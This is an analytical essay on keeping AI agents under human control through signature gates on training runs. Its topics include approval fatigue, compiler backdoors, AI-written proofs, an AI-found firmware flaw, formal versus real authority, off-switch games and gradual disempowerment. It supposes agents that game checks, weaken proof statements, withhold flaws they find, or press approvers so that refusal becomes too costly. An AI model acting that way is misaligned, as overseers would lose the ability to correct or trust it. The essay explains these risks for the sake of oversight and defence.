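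A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfectly careful user would accept 97% of them. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew it was a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run.

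Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automatic check by an AI model blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

The testers had no stake in the outcome because the code was not their own, so people who guard a real system would probably do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt people less often. But the drop during a session is harder to explain by these factors, and an approver with forty plans a day would face similar pressure.

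The results also suggest that a tired person adds little as a backup to an automatic check. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only six of those. Together they would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than the check alone. One reason to keep the human signature at the gate is that the check has weaknesses an agent might learn to exploit. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

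Fatigue changes how well an approval threshold works. The table compares three rules for five approvers, on the assumption that all five review every plan and make mistakes independently. The detection rates come from the coding experiment, so they are only illustrative for training plans.

| Rule | Thief gets enough keys (5% risk per key) | Bad plan passes if each approver detects 13.6% | Bad plan passes if each approver detects 89% |
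|---|---|---|---|
| Any one signature | 23% | Almost always | 44% |
| Any three signatures | 0.12% | 98% | 1.1% |
| All five signatures | 0.00003% | 48% | 0.002% |

The three-signature rule works very well against theft, but it is worse against inattention than a single approver, who would let 86% of bad plans pass. A majority rule makes the approvers' most likely decision even more likely to prevail, so it helps only if each approver is more likely than not to notice the problem. The company could still require three signatures but let any of the five approvers block a plan. The share of bad plans that pass would then be 48%, as in the last row, without every run depending on all five keys. One stolen key would be enough to block the company's training runs, though starting one would still take three.

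### Fewer approvals, separate screens and delays

The obvious response to approval fatigue is to ask people less often, about more important things. Anthropic's data give this some support. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests about single commands. Many of those users probably wanted a different approach and had not spotted any danger, but they must at least have read the plan.

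Bybit shows the danger of relying only on asking for approval less often. Its signers had just one transfer to approve every two or three weeks, the sums were large, and one signer was the chief executive. They still approved a transfer on the basis of a false display. Less frequent requests give people more time to check each one, but people also need something reliable to check it against. Each approval also covers more, so a mistake does more damage.

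Ledger, which makes hardware wallets, recommends independent displays. In its design for companies, an encrypted channel connects each approver's device to the module that signs, without going through the website, and the module executes exactly what appears on the device's screen. Ledger sells this equipment, and Zhou was using one of its devices when he signed, but the principle is sound. It works best if the displays are also independent of each other, because five identical devices with the same firmware would have the same flaws. The company might therefore use two or three different makes, and the agent should not update any of them.

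The explanation that comes with a plan matters as well as the screen. For its automatic check, Anthropic removes the agent's justifications so that they can't persuade the checker to make a bad decision. The checker receives only the user's messages and the proposed actions, and in Anthropic's tests it performed worse when given more. Human approvers need context that a command alone doesn't provide, so the company could have them read the plan first and the agent's summary afterwards. A second summary by somebody else would also help, as long as the agent can't edit it.

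A delay after signing gives people a chance to catch mistakes. The Wilson Center suggests one for large withdrawals, which might have let Bybit freeze the ether in time. The DNS root has a similar built-in delay. Verisign usually receives the signed file the next day and verifies it before using any of the signatures in the following quarter. A day's wait would matter little for a six-day training run, but it might be too long for an urgent security fix, and engineers would soon want an exception.

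A delay helps only if somebody uses it to check what was actually signed. If Bybit's staff had waited a day and then checked the transfer on Safe's website, they might well have seen the same false description again. Signatures in Safe's system are public, so Rivas and colleagues suggest a separate internal service that compares each signed transaction with the company's policies. The gate could hold every signed plan for a day and send it to somebody who did not sign it. That person should read it on a machine the agent doesn't run and be able to cancel it without anyone else's agreement.

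## Trusted components that AI systems write, check and attack

Even careful approvers can't make up for a gate built with flaws. By the time the company needs version 3, the agent will probably write most of its software, and having a few people write the gate by hand may seem slow and even risky. The agent could write the code, prove it correct, compile it and search it for flaws. But the gate exists to constrain the agent, so the company has to decide which of these jobs it can give the agent.

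### Thompson's compiler

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson explained why reading a program's source code is not enough to trust it. He described a C compiler that was itself written in C, so engineers used the old version to compile each new one.

Thompson imagined changing the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that only he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this. So he imagined adding another change, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. The source of both programs would then be clean, but the compiler would still add the password to each new copy of the login program and both changes to each new copy of itself.

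Ken Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He had read about compiler backdoors in an Air Force critique of the Multics operating system.

In the cluster, suppose people read every line of version 3, but the agent maintains the server that compiles it. A tampered compiler could add a way past the signature check. Measured boot would record the hash of the tampered gate, but remote attestation would not catch the change because the company takes its reference value from the same build.

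### Three ways to check a build

David A. Wheeler published a reply in 2005, called diverse double-compiling, that uses a second compiler with a different origin.

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The result contains different machine instructions from the suspect, because another tool produced it, but it should behave the same way.
2. Use that result to compile the same source again.
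3. Compare the new file with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler came from compiling its own source with itself, the two files match. A hidden addition makes them differ, unless the second compiler contains a matching trap. The files also match if the source is malicious, so somebody still has to read it.

The comparison works only if compiling the same source in the same way always produces the same file. Often it doesn't, because build tools insert the date or process files in a varying order. Developers of Debian Linux and other projects have spent years removing such differences, and call the result reproducible builds. If the gate's build were reproducible, three approvers could each compile version 3 on their own machine and compare hashes. To avoid detection, the agent would have to tamper with all three machines, or with a compiler that all three had downloaded.

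A third approach starts from a program small enough for people to read byte by byte. This seed builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, and so on up to a modern compiler. In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, a Linux distribution, reduced the seed to 357 bytes. The process still needed a processor, a running kernel and a program to manage the steps, and any of these could be compromised.

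All these checks rely on independence, and an agent that runs every machine in the company could remove it. The cheapest way to protect the gate is probably to repeat the build on a couple of offline laptops of different makes that the agent has never managed.

### A proof from an untrusted author

Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them by multiplying, whether or not the person who supplied them was honest. Formal proofs have the same advantage, because finding one may take months but checking it is mechanical.

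Programs such as Isabelle, Rocq and Lean contain a small checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from a short list of logical rules. The rest of the program, including any AI model attached to it, only suggests steps. Bernstein (2026) notes that people with enough confidence in their checker have been happy to let language models write proofs. His example is a set of textbook proofs for HOL Light, whose checker is only a few hundred lines long and has survived particularly intense audits.

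A proof that passes a sound checker is valid even if the agent that wrote it wanted to deceive everyone. This is the strongest reason to think that people can rely on a component that AI helped to build. If the agent only reviews the gate and reports that it is correct, the approver has to trust the agent. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a working system that uses checked proofs for cryptographic code. Two AI provers propose proofs, people write others, and Lean checks them all in the same way.

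The checker then becomes a root of trust for the proof, and Thompson's argument applies to it. Checkers also have ordinary bugs. Rocq's developers keep a public list of past bugs that could have let somebody prove a false statement, and an agent under pressure to produce accepted proofs might find another. But a checker is small, rarely changes and serves many projects, so reviewing it is a much better use of human attention than reviewing a million-line proof. The company can also run the same proof through two checkers written by different people.

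### How much AI can prove

seL4 has become a common test of whether AI can write proofs about real systems. In an early attempt called Selene, GPT-4 proved 27.06% of 340 selected seL4 theorems. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained AutoReal-Prover, a model small enough for an organisation to run on its own machines, which proved 51.67% of a different set of 660. They trained it on about 200,000 proof steps with explanations, and gave it the relevant definitions and earlier results along with each theorem.

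A month later, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 77.6% on another benchmark, FVEL. Its model suggests one proof step at a time. Conventional tools repair the steps that Isabelle rejects, discard any proof attempt that a counterexample rules out, and try to finish the proof if the model gets stuck.

| System | Theorems from seL4 | Proved |
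|---|---|---|
| Selene, with GPT-4 | 340, selected | 27.06% |
| FVEL's own fine-tuned models | 1,077, the benchmark's test set | 8% |
| AutoReal-Prover | 660, from theories the seL4 project lists as important | 51.67% |
| He and colleagues | FVEL benchmark | 77.6% |

Only the second and fourth rows use the same benchmark, so the rows do not form a single trend. Selene's theorems had proofs of one to five steps, and almost 40% needed only one line, whereas AutoReal-Prover was tested on every theorem in its chosen theories. The rise from 27% to 52% therefore probably understates the improvement.

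In every row, though, people had already done much of the hardest work by stating each theorem and breaking the proof into pieces of manageable size. The original team spent most of the first stage of its proof on invariants, which the models in these tests didn't have to find. He and colleagues also report that their system cut experts' proof-writing effort by 71.1% on average. Applied to the 11 person-years of proof work specific to seL4, that would leave about three, but the saving may well be smaller for a team that starts with no theorems. In the project by Klaus and colleagues, people still chose the specifications and found the loop invariants.

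General coding agents have since outperformed some of these specialized tools. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gave whole lemmas to Claude Code, which had no special training for the Coq proof assistant (now called Rocq), and got better results than purpose-built systems.

The most impressive result so far is in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, where Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to prove properties of a whole kernel. The kernel, xv6, is a small Unix-like system that MIT uses for teaching. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly and was not designed for verification. The work took 102 days, including the time spent inventing the framework, and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof. If both researchers worked on it every day, that is under seven person-months, compared with 20 person-years for the original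 seL4 proof.

The ratio somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because the seL4 team had to develop methods that later projects could reuse. The agents also relied on the two researchers, who designed the overall plan and the important intermediate specifications and wrote prompts totaling about three times the length of their paper. The researchers did not read the proofs, since the checker is there to make that unnecessary. Reading them would hardly have been possible anyway, because there were 240 lines of proof for each line of kernel, roughly ten times seL4's original ratio.

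Their theorem covers several things that seL4's proofs assume or leave out, including the boot code, the assembly code, and eight processor cores running at once. It also applies to the compiled file, not the source. This is another answer to Thompson, because any trap that a compiler added would be in that file and the proof would have to account for it, so the compiler doesn't need to be trusted.

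Unlike seL4's confidentiality proof, the theorem does not rule out leaks of information between programs. It also depends on a model of the RISC-V processor and the devices around it. During the work, the researchers found a bug in the official processor model. If they had missed it, they might have proved the kernel correct for a processor that behaves differently from real ones.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

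A checker confirms that a proof establishes its theorem. It has no way to tell whether this is the theorem people wanted.

*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (November 2026) found that AI agents tend to weaken what they have to prove, or add unsound assumptions, if that makes the proof compile. People had to audit the definitions and theorem statements by hand. *Turing Agent* (2026) tested a system that translates theorems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. With two models, Lean accepted 97% and 99% of the translations, but only 57% and 62% succeeded. About two in five of the translations that compiled were therefore failures.

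Suppose the company asks the agent to prove that one approval can never start two runs. The agent might prove only that this holds if every plan reaches the gate once. Any checker would accept the proof, and the theorem might have the right name, but the added condition excludes the case the company was worried about. The agent could do this without malice, just by preferring a proof that compiles over one that doesn't.

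People therefore have to read the theorem and every definition it relies on. For a gate, these may take up a few pages, which is manageable if somebody insists on keeping them that short. Kaashoek and Zeldovich set a good example by stating exactly what they proved instead of calling xv6 correct. They proved that if a user types a command to display "hello world", the system can reply only with "hello world" or one of a list of errors.

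A system that never displayed anything would also satisfy this theorem, so they ran their system and confirmed that it answers. Similarly, a gate that never opens would provably never release processors without a signature, but a simple test would reveal the mistake.

### Provably safe AI and its critics

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose extending the method from small components to AI systems in general. People would run powerful AI only on hardware that refuses to run any program without a proof that it meets human specifications. AI would search for both the program and the proof, and people would need to trust only the specification and the checker. They argue that even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible, so the method should keep working however capable the AI becomes.

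David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more general design in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), with three parts: a model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a certificate people can check. The certificate either shows that the AI's behaviour meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world behaves like the model. In 2024, ARIA, a British government research agency, launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on this approach, with Dalrymple as its director.

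The proof guarantees safety only if the world behaves like the model. Suppose the agent controls the fans in a server room that must stay below 40 degrees. In the model, the temperature rises by at most 2 degrees a minute and stops rising as soon as the fans run at full speed. A controller checks the temperature every minute and turns the fans to full at 37 degrees or more. A verifier can prove that the room never goes above 39 degrees. If a delivery driver then leaves boxes in front of a vent and the temperature rises by 4 degrees a minute, the room can reach nearly 41 degrees before the next check, even though the proof contains no error.

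Andrew Dickson's central objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that a proof is about symbols, so a guarantee about physical events also requires an accurate model and accurate measurements of the starting conditions. For many of the harms feared from AI, such as those that depend on living bodies or human behaviour, nobody has a model anywhere near good enough. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't solve this, because the main difficulty is getting the models and measurements.

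I find no good reply to Dickson in the results on kernels, which all concern machines that people designed to follow a written specification.

 

Dickson's objection is much weaker against the gate. The gate's specification mentions only plans, signatures and orders, which are already symbols, and it assumes little about the world beyond processors obeying signed orders. The design leaves the person who signs to judge whether an approved run will be harmful, which is the kind of question he doubts anyone can formalise.

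The same gap can exist between proved components. At the 2026 seL4 Summit, Anjana Rajan of the company Atalanta argued that a system may remain unpredictable even when each part behaves exactly as proven. A proved gate, kernel and signing device could still fail when combined if each proof assumed something about the other components that nobody checked.

### A firmware flaw from 2008

People use AI both to prove small programs correct and to find flaws in large ones. In 2026, AI models at two companies separately found the same serious flaw in EDK II, the open-source code that most hardware makers base their UEFI firmware on.

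The flaw, CVE-2026-97631, was in the code that lets a machine load its operating system over a network, as companies often do when setting up many servers at once. Anyone who could reach a machine during this process could run their own code before the operating system loaded, without a password. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), Google's researchers used the flaw in a laboratory to start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot switched on. TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, rated its severity 9.5 out of 10.

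The mistake dated from April 2008. According to Anthropic's account, as relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, maintainers had since revised the code four times, security auditors had reviewed it, and several projects had tested it with random inputs. People had assumed that so much use and review of public code would expose a serious error, but it did not. The package had also had no designated maintainer since mid-2023. TianoCore knew this, and in February 2026 ranked it as the unmaintained package most in need of a maintainer.

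Google's firmware team found the flaw in May with a system built on its Gemini models. The system filters and cross-checks possible flaws before an engineer sees them. Anthropic found the flaw in early September. Its *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) credits an internal research model, which worked from the source code alone and also wrote a fix, tests, and patches for older versions. Anthropic's researchers verified these before sending the fix to the maintainers.

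An AI model wrote this fix for code that Secure Boot depends on in a great many servers, which is an example of the circularity this section describes. Human checking seems to have worked here. But nobody was in charge of the package, and it's unclear who would be expected to notice a subtle mistake in the next AI-written fix.

The source code was fixed fairly quickly, but updating the affected machines is taking longer. AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026) dates the corrected code to October 15 and the first fixed firmware it lists from the server maker HPE to November 11. Anthropic expects the rollout to take months. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reported no known real-world attacks as of December 2, but said that exploit code was already public.

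An agent that reinstalls the cluster's servers over the network is well placed to exploit such a flaw. It could read the public fix on the day it appeared, and it also installs the firmware updates.

### What an extra line of trusted code costs

Dino Dai Zovi argues that AI makes unnecessary trusted code a much greater liability. The EDK II flaw fits his argument, because many machines contain network-boot code they don't need. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes another case, in which Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who had never found a remotely exploitable flaw in the Linux kernel before, used Claude Code to find several.

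A rough calculation shows what follows from the argument. If a program has *n* flaws, and an attacker has an independent chance *p* of finding and exploiting each one in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If code has half a flaw per thousand lines, a 2,000-line gate has one flaw and 7.1 million lines of firmware have 3,550. Suppose *p* is one in 100,000 today and AI multiplies it by 100.

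| Code | Flaws | Chance of a successful attack today | With *p* 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Firmware | 3,550 | 3.5% | 97% |
| Firmware with a tenth of the code removed | 3,195 | 3.1% | 96% |

The value of *p* is invented, and real flaws are neither independent nor equally easy to find. But the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact figures. The large program goes from probably safe to almost certainly broken, while the small one stays fairly safe. Trimming a tenth of the firmware hardly matters once AI can search it for flaws. Dai Zovi is right about the direction, but his argument supports replacing the firmware with something far smaller much more than trimming it.

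The calculation leaves out the defenders, who have the same tools. If the owner searches first and fixes whatever turns up, *n* falls before the attacker arrives. Proof does this more thoroughly. Kaashoek and Zeldovich uncovered 11 bugs, or 1.7 per thousand lines, in xv6, a system kept small and simple so that students can read it. AI therefore makes unchecked lines riskier, but it also makes them easier to check. If a gate's owner has the resources for a proof, a necessary line may even be easier to trust than it was five years ago.

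Firmware gets much less of this benefit. A machine's owners usually can't change its firmware themselves, fixes pass through several companies, and nobody is responsible for some parts of the code. Defenders twice found the EDK II flaw before attackers did, but most servers still had to wait for a fix. Finding flaws faster doesn't help much when installing the fixes is the slow step, and attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw.

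Line count is a crude measure. This flaw was serious because strangers could reach the code before the machine had checked anything. For the gate's machine, the company should look for firmware that leaves out network start-up. Switching it off in the settings is second best. Manufacturers who only hid the UEFI Shell found that hiding it was not enough.

The company will still want AI models to search the remaining code for flaws, and using models from different developers lets it roughly estimate how many they miss. If one model reports ten flaws and another reports eight, with four in common, a standard estimate of the total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. The models have found 14 between them, so about six are still undiscovered. Models with similar training probably overlook the same flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The method also fails if a model withholds flaws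 it finds, and the agent that the gate constrains would have the most to gain from doing so. The company can use any flaw that agent reports, but it should not treat the agent's report of no flaws as evidence that there are none.

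## Formal authority and real control after the handover

The company can prove the gate correct, close the ways around it and give the keys to careful people with reliable screens, so that no training run starts without their signatures. Those people may still have little say over which runs take place if they can't tell a good plan from a bad one, or if refusing would have consequences they can't accept.

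### The right to decide and control over decisions

Economists studied this problem in companies long before anyone gave work to AI agents. Shareholders have authority over a board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions.

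In their model, a principal who has formal authority and an agent who works for her consider several projects that look alike at first. At least one project would be very bad for each of them, so neither would pick blindly. The principal finds out what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*. If the principal finds out, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent finds out, it recommends its own favourite, and she accepts because she expects that project to be better than nothing. The agent therefore has real authority with probability

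(1 − *E*)*e*

Suppose the approvers still design many training runs themselves when the company installs the gate. Ten years later, the agent designs all the runs, and few people can follow its reasoning.

| | *E* | *e* | Approver decides | Agent decides | Neither knows enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Ten years later | 0.05 | 0.99 | 5% | 94% | 1% |

The approver's veto is exactly the same in both rows.

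How much the company loses depends on how well the agent's aims match its own. Let α be the value to the principal of the agent's favourite project, as a fraction of the value of her own favourite. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, she can expect a fraction *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α of the best possible result. Over the ten years, this fraction falls from 99% to 94% if α is 0.95, and from 93% to 33% if α is 0.3.

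*E* can fall without anyone being careless. Being informed gains the principal 1 − α*e* of the best result, and she weighs that gain against the effort of investigating. If α is 0.9, the gain is 55% when *e* is 0.5 but only 11% when *e* is 0.99. A sensible approver therefore spends less time on the plans of a capable agent that seems to share the company's aims. If α is really 0.3 and *e* is 0.99, studying the plans would gain 70%, but the approver may have to study them to learn that α is so low.

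The agent may also have little reason to make that study easier. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate gains from helping the principal investigate only if β is greater than *e*, where β is the fraction of the subordinate's best possible payoff that it gets from the principal's favourite project. With *e* at 0.99, the agent's interests would have to match the principal's almost perfectly.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that principal-agent theory applies only imperfectly to AI, because economists developed it for agents who maximise their own utility under a contract. For example, Aghion and Tirole find that close supervision discourages subordinates from taking initiative, but an AI agent might work just as hard either way. The formula for real authority carries over better, since it mainly requires that one side knows more than the other. *Behavioural feasible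 set* (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI systems that propose the options and frame the trade-offs. Such a system can acquire real authority even if managers keep the final sign-off.

In the basic model, a principal who knows little accepts the agent's proposal because any serious project is at least as good for her as none. Aghion and Tirole note that this changes if one of the serious projects would harm her. A good strategy is then to refuse everything until the agent gives her verifiable evidence that rules out the harmful project. Training runs fit this version better, because a dangerous run is much worse than idle processors. A formal proof would be ideal evidence, but it can settle few of the questions that matter about a training plan. The strategy also works only while the company can tolerate idle processors.

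### Why an AI system might accept a refusal

An uninformed approver would be less of a problem if the agent wanted people to catch its mistakes. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine would have a reason to let a person stop it. In their model, a robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure whether the human would want the action it is considering. It can act without asking, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and let the human decide.

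Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A perfect human judge would allow the action only if it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot benefits because it learns from the human's decision whether the action is good.

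Real people make mistakes. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) describes a simple version in which the human acts rationally only with a fixed probability. If the judge errs with probability *p*, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10(1 − *p*) − 0.4 × 10*p* = 6 − 10*p*

This is more than 2 only while *p* is below 0.4, the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. With these payoffs, a robot 99% sure of its action would defer only to someone who erred less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. As the agent becomes more capable, it may likewise have good reason not to defer to its approvers.

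An approver who signs everything out of fatigue gives the agent no reason to bypass them. They never block a good action, so deferring to them is worth 2, the same as acting. So even if an agent waits for signatures, the company can't conclude that the signatures control anything.

Even a perfectly rational human may not know enough. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI assistant has code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether her operating system is old or new, and only the assistant knows which system the code suits. Running the right code has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Running new code on the old system crashes it, for a payoff of −5, while old code fails harmlessly on the new system, for a payoff of −1. All four combinations are equally likely.

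If the assistant always asks permission but can't describe the code, the human does best to approve only on the new system, and the average is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So an assistant that fully shares the human's aims may still have a reason to bypass her. If it could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision correctly, and the average would be 2. In this game, requiring permission every time lowers the average only if the assistant can't explain what it knows. Garber and colleagues also found that a simple remedy like giving the human more information can backfire by making the assistant defer less.

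All these results assume that the machine's goal is already to do what is best for the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that making an AI system pursue that goal is a difficult open problem. An agent might instead value a training run at 10 regardless of how the run affects the company. Acting is then worth 10, and deferring is worth 10 times the chance of approval, so the agent would bypass any approver who might refuse.

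*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes specific goals that would guarantee deference in a version of the game, but developers would still have to give a real system those goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Paul Christiano's influential argument that training would make AI systems accept correction without such a design, because it can reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown, but adds that no result yet settles the question.

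The gate avoids this assumption by removing the option to act without permission. An agent that wants the run for its own reasons has to wait for a signature just like one that shares the company's aims. But the gate doesn't make the agent honest. An agent that can't bypass the approver can still try to raise the chance of approval through what it tells the approver or by making the consequences of refusal worse.

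### When the company can't afford to refuse

Refusal can also become harder without anyone planning it. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI system seizing it. Companies, governments and cultures respond to people partly because they need people to do the work and make the decisions. If machines become more competitive at almost all of this, those institutions can carry on without people, who then lose much of their influence over them. The losses may also reinforce each other, for instance if a government that no longer needs its citizens' labour does less to protect their economic position.

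In an 80,000 Hours interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, compares this to the decline of monarchy. Kings began with absolute power and ended as figureheads with little freedom to act. In Britain a bill still needs the monarch's assent to become law, but no monarch has refused it since 1708, and refusing it now would cause a constitutional crisis.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that disempowerment scenarios include the feedback that makes disempowerment worse but omit the feedback that would slow it. People notice what is happening to them, organise and resist, and he thinks major social conflict could redirect the process long before it is complete. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, finds that the paths without power-seeking AI still rely on some misalignment, and he considers them less worrying.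 Powerful people also have selfish reasons to keep their power, and could ask AI advisers whether a new arrangement would take it away.

The usual reply to the last point is competition. Suppose one company tells its agent to make the company as strong as possible, and a rival gives its agent the same goal but adds the condition that people must stay in charge. If the condition slows the rival down and only the stronger company survives, the surviving company won't have people in charge. This pressure is real, but markets usually have room for more than one company, and a law could impose the same condition on all of them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete through teams of humans and AI assistants. That would leave some time to respond, but such teams could also win while their work drifted away from human values.

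Jedlička's objection is a good reason to avoid confident forecasts about whole societies, but it is less reassuring for a single company, where dependence can grow through hundreds of small decisions that nobody has a strong reason to resist.

In the cluster, refusing an ordinary run does little harm, because the gate fails closed and the processors sit idle. But suppose the agent now also runs the company's accounts, customer service and security. It asks to train its successor, and reports that the present version won't be able to withstand next year's cyberattacks. The report may be true. If the approver withholds the signature, no run will start, but the company will have to face the attacks with an inadequate agent or replace it with people who have never done the work. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, doing nothing is now a large loss, so even a somewhat harmful plan can be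 better than none. It is therefore no longer safe for the approver to refuse every request until the agent provides good evidence.

Stopping the agent altogether is harder still. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who can reverse the agent's choice only at a cost *c*, and who therefore does so only when the gain is greater than *c*. Suppose the company earns $5 million a day. At first, engineers could take over the agent's work in two days, so *c* is $10 million. Ten years later they would need 60 days, and *c* is $300 million. If the engineers suspect that the agent is about to cause a loss of $1 billion, stopping it is worthwhile only if

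probability that they are right × $1 billion > *c*

At first, a probability of loss above 1% is enough to justify stopping the agent. After ten years, the probability has to be above 30%, and a $200 million loss would not justify stopping the agent even if the loss were certain. These figures are invented and count only the company's own losses. If most of the harm would fall on other people, the company has even less reason to stop the agent.

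*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. A company that depends on an AI agent and would need 60 days to replace it is in a bad position but can still recover, though it might not if nobody could do the agent's work.

### Keeping refusal affordable and informed

The most direct response is to keep *c* low by having people regularly rehearse manual alternatives. Once a quarter, the company could switch the agent off in one part of its business and have staff run that part for a day. If these drills kept the recovery time to five days, *c* would be $25 million and the engineers could act on a suspicion of 2.5%. Ten engineers at $500,000 a year each would cost as much as one day's revenue. The staff would need instructions and passwords that the agent can't change. They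 would only have to keep essential services running while somebody investigated, not match the agent's output.

This becomes harder when the agent does work that no number of people could do. The fallback might then be an older, simpler AI system that the company understands better, like the secondary controller on the Boeing 777. The company would have to turn down work that the fallback couldn't do, which is expensive, and a competitor may not do the same.

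Another reply is to limit the veto to a few decisions that people can judge. Aghion and Tirole likewise describe superiors who overrule subordinates only in important matters. An approver who reviews forty plans in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. Reducing the load to two plans in a forty-hour week would give them 20 hours for each. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors.

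But if the agent decides which matters are important, it controls which questions people consider. A fixed rule is safer, such as requiring a signature for every run above a certain size and every change to the agent itself. Extra time helps only with plans that people can understand. If a week of study leaves *E* at 0.05, the agent still makes 94% of the decisions.

Aghion and Tirole show that a principal with less time is more likely to approve a proposal without investigating it properly, so an agent with different aims may gain by submitting its proposal late. The company should probably examine late requests more closely than early ones, which again requires it to be able to wait.

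Independent advisers could raise *E* without taking as much of the approver's time. *Behavioural feasible set* cites work by Mathias Dewatripont and Tirole, who found that advocates tend to present selective information but competition between them limits this. The company could have an AI system from another developer argue against each plan. If this adviser informs the approver in 60% of the cases they would otherwise not understand, *E* rises from 0.05 to 0.62, and the agent's share of decisions falls from 94% to 38%.

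That calculation assumes the approver can check what the adviser reports, for example that a particular file in the training data doesn't match its description. If the approver can only choose which machine to believe, much of the agent's real authority passes to the adviser rather than the approver. An adviser that can't determine whether a plan is good could still usefully warn that approving it would make the next one harder to refuse.

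The manual alternative is the most important of these replies once dependence is severe, because better information doesn't help an approver who can't act on it. It is also the easiest to neglect, because it produces nothing in a normal year.

The company can't judge how much real control it has by counting refusals alone. Aghion and Tirole suggest the number of times a superior overrules subordinates as one measure of real authority, but warn that subordinates may not propose what they expect the superior to reject. A year without refusals could therefore mean that the agent submits only plans the approvers would want, or that the approvers sign whatever it submits. To find out which, somebody outside the agent's control could occasionally submit a plan with a known fault and see whether the approvers catch it. The drills would show how long the company could manage if the approvers refused.
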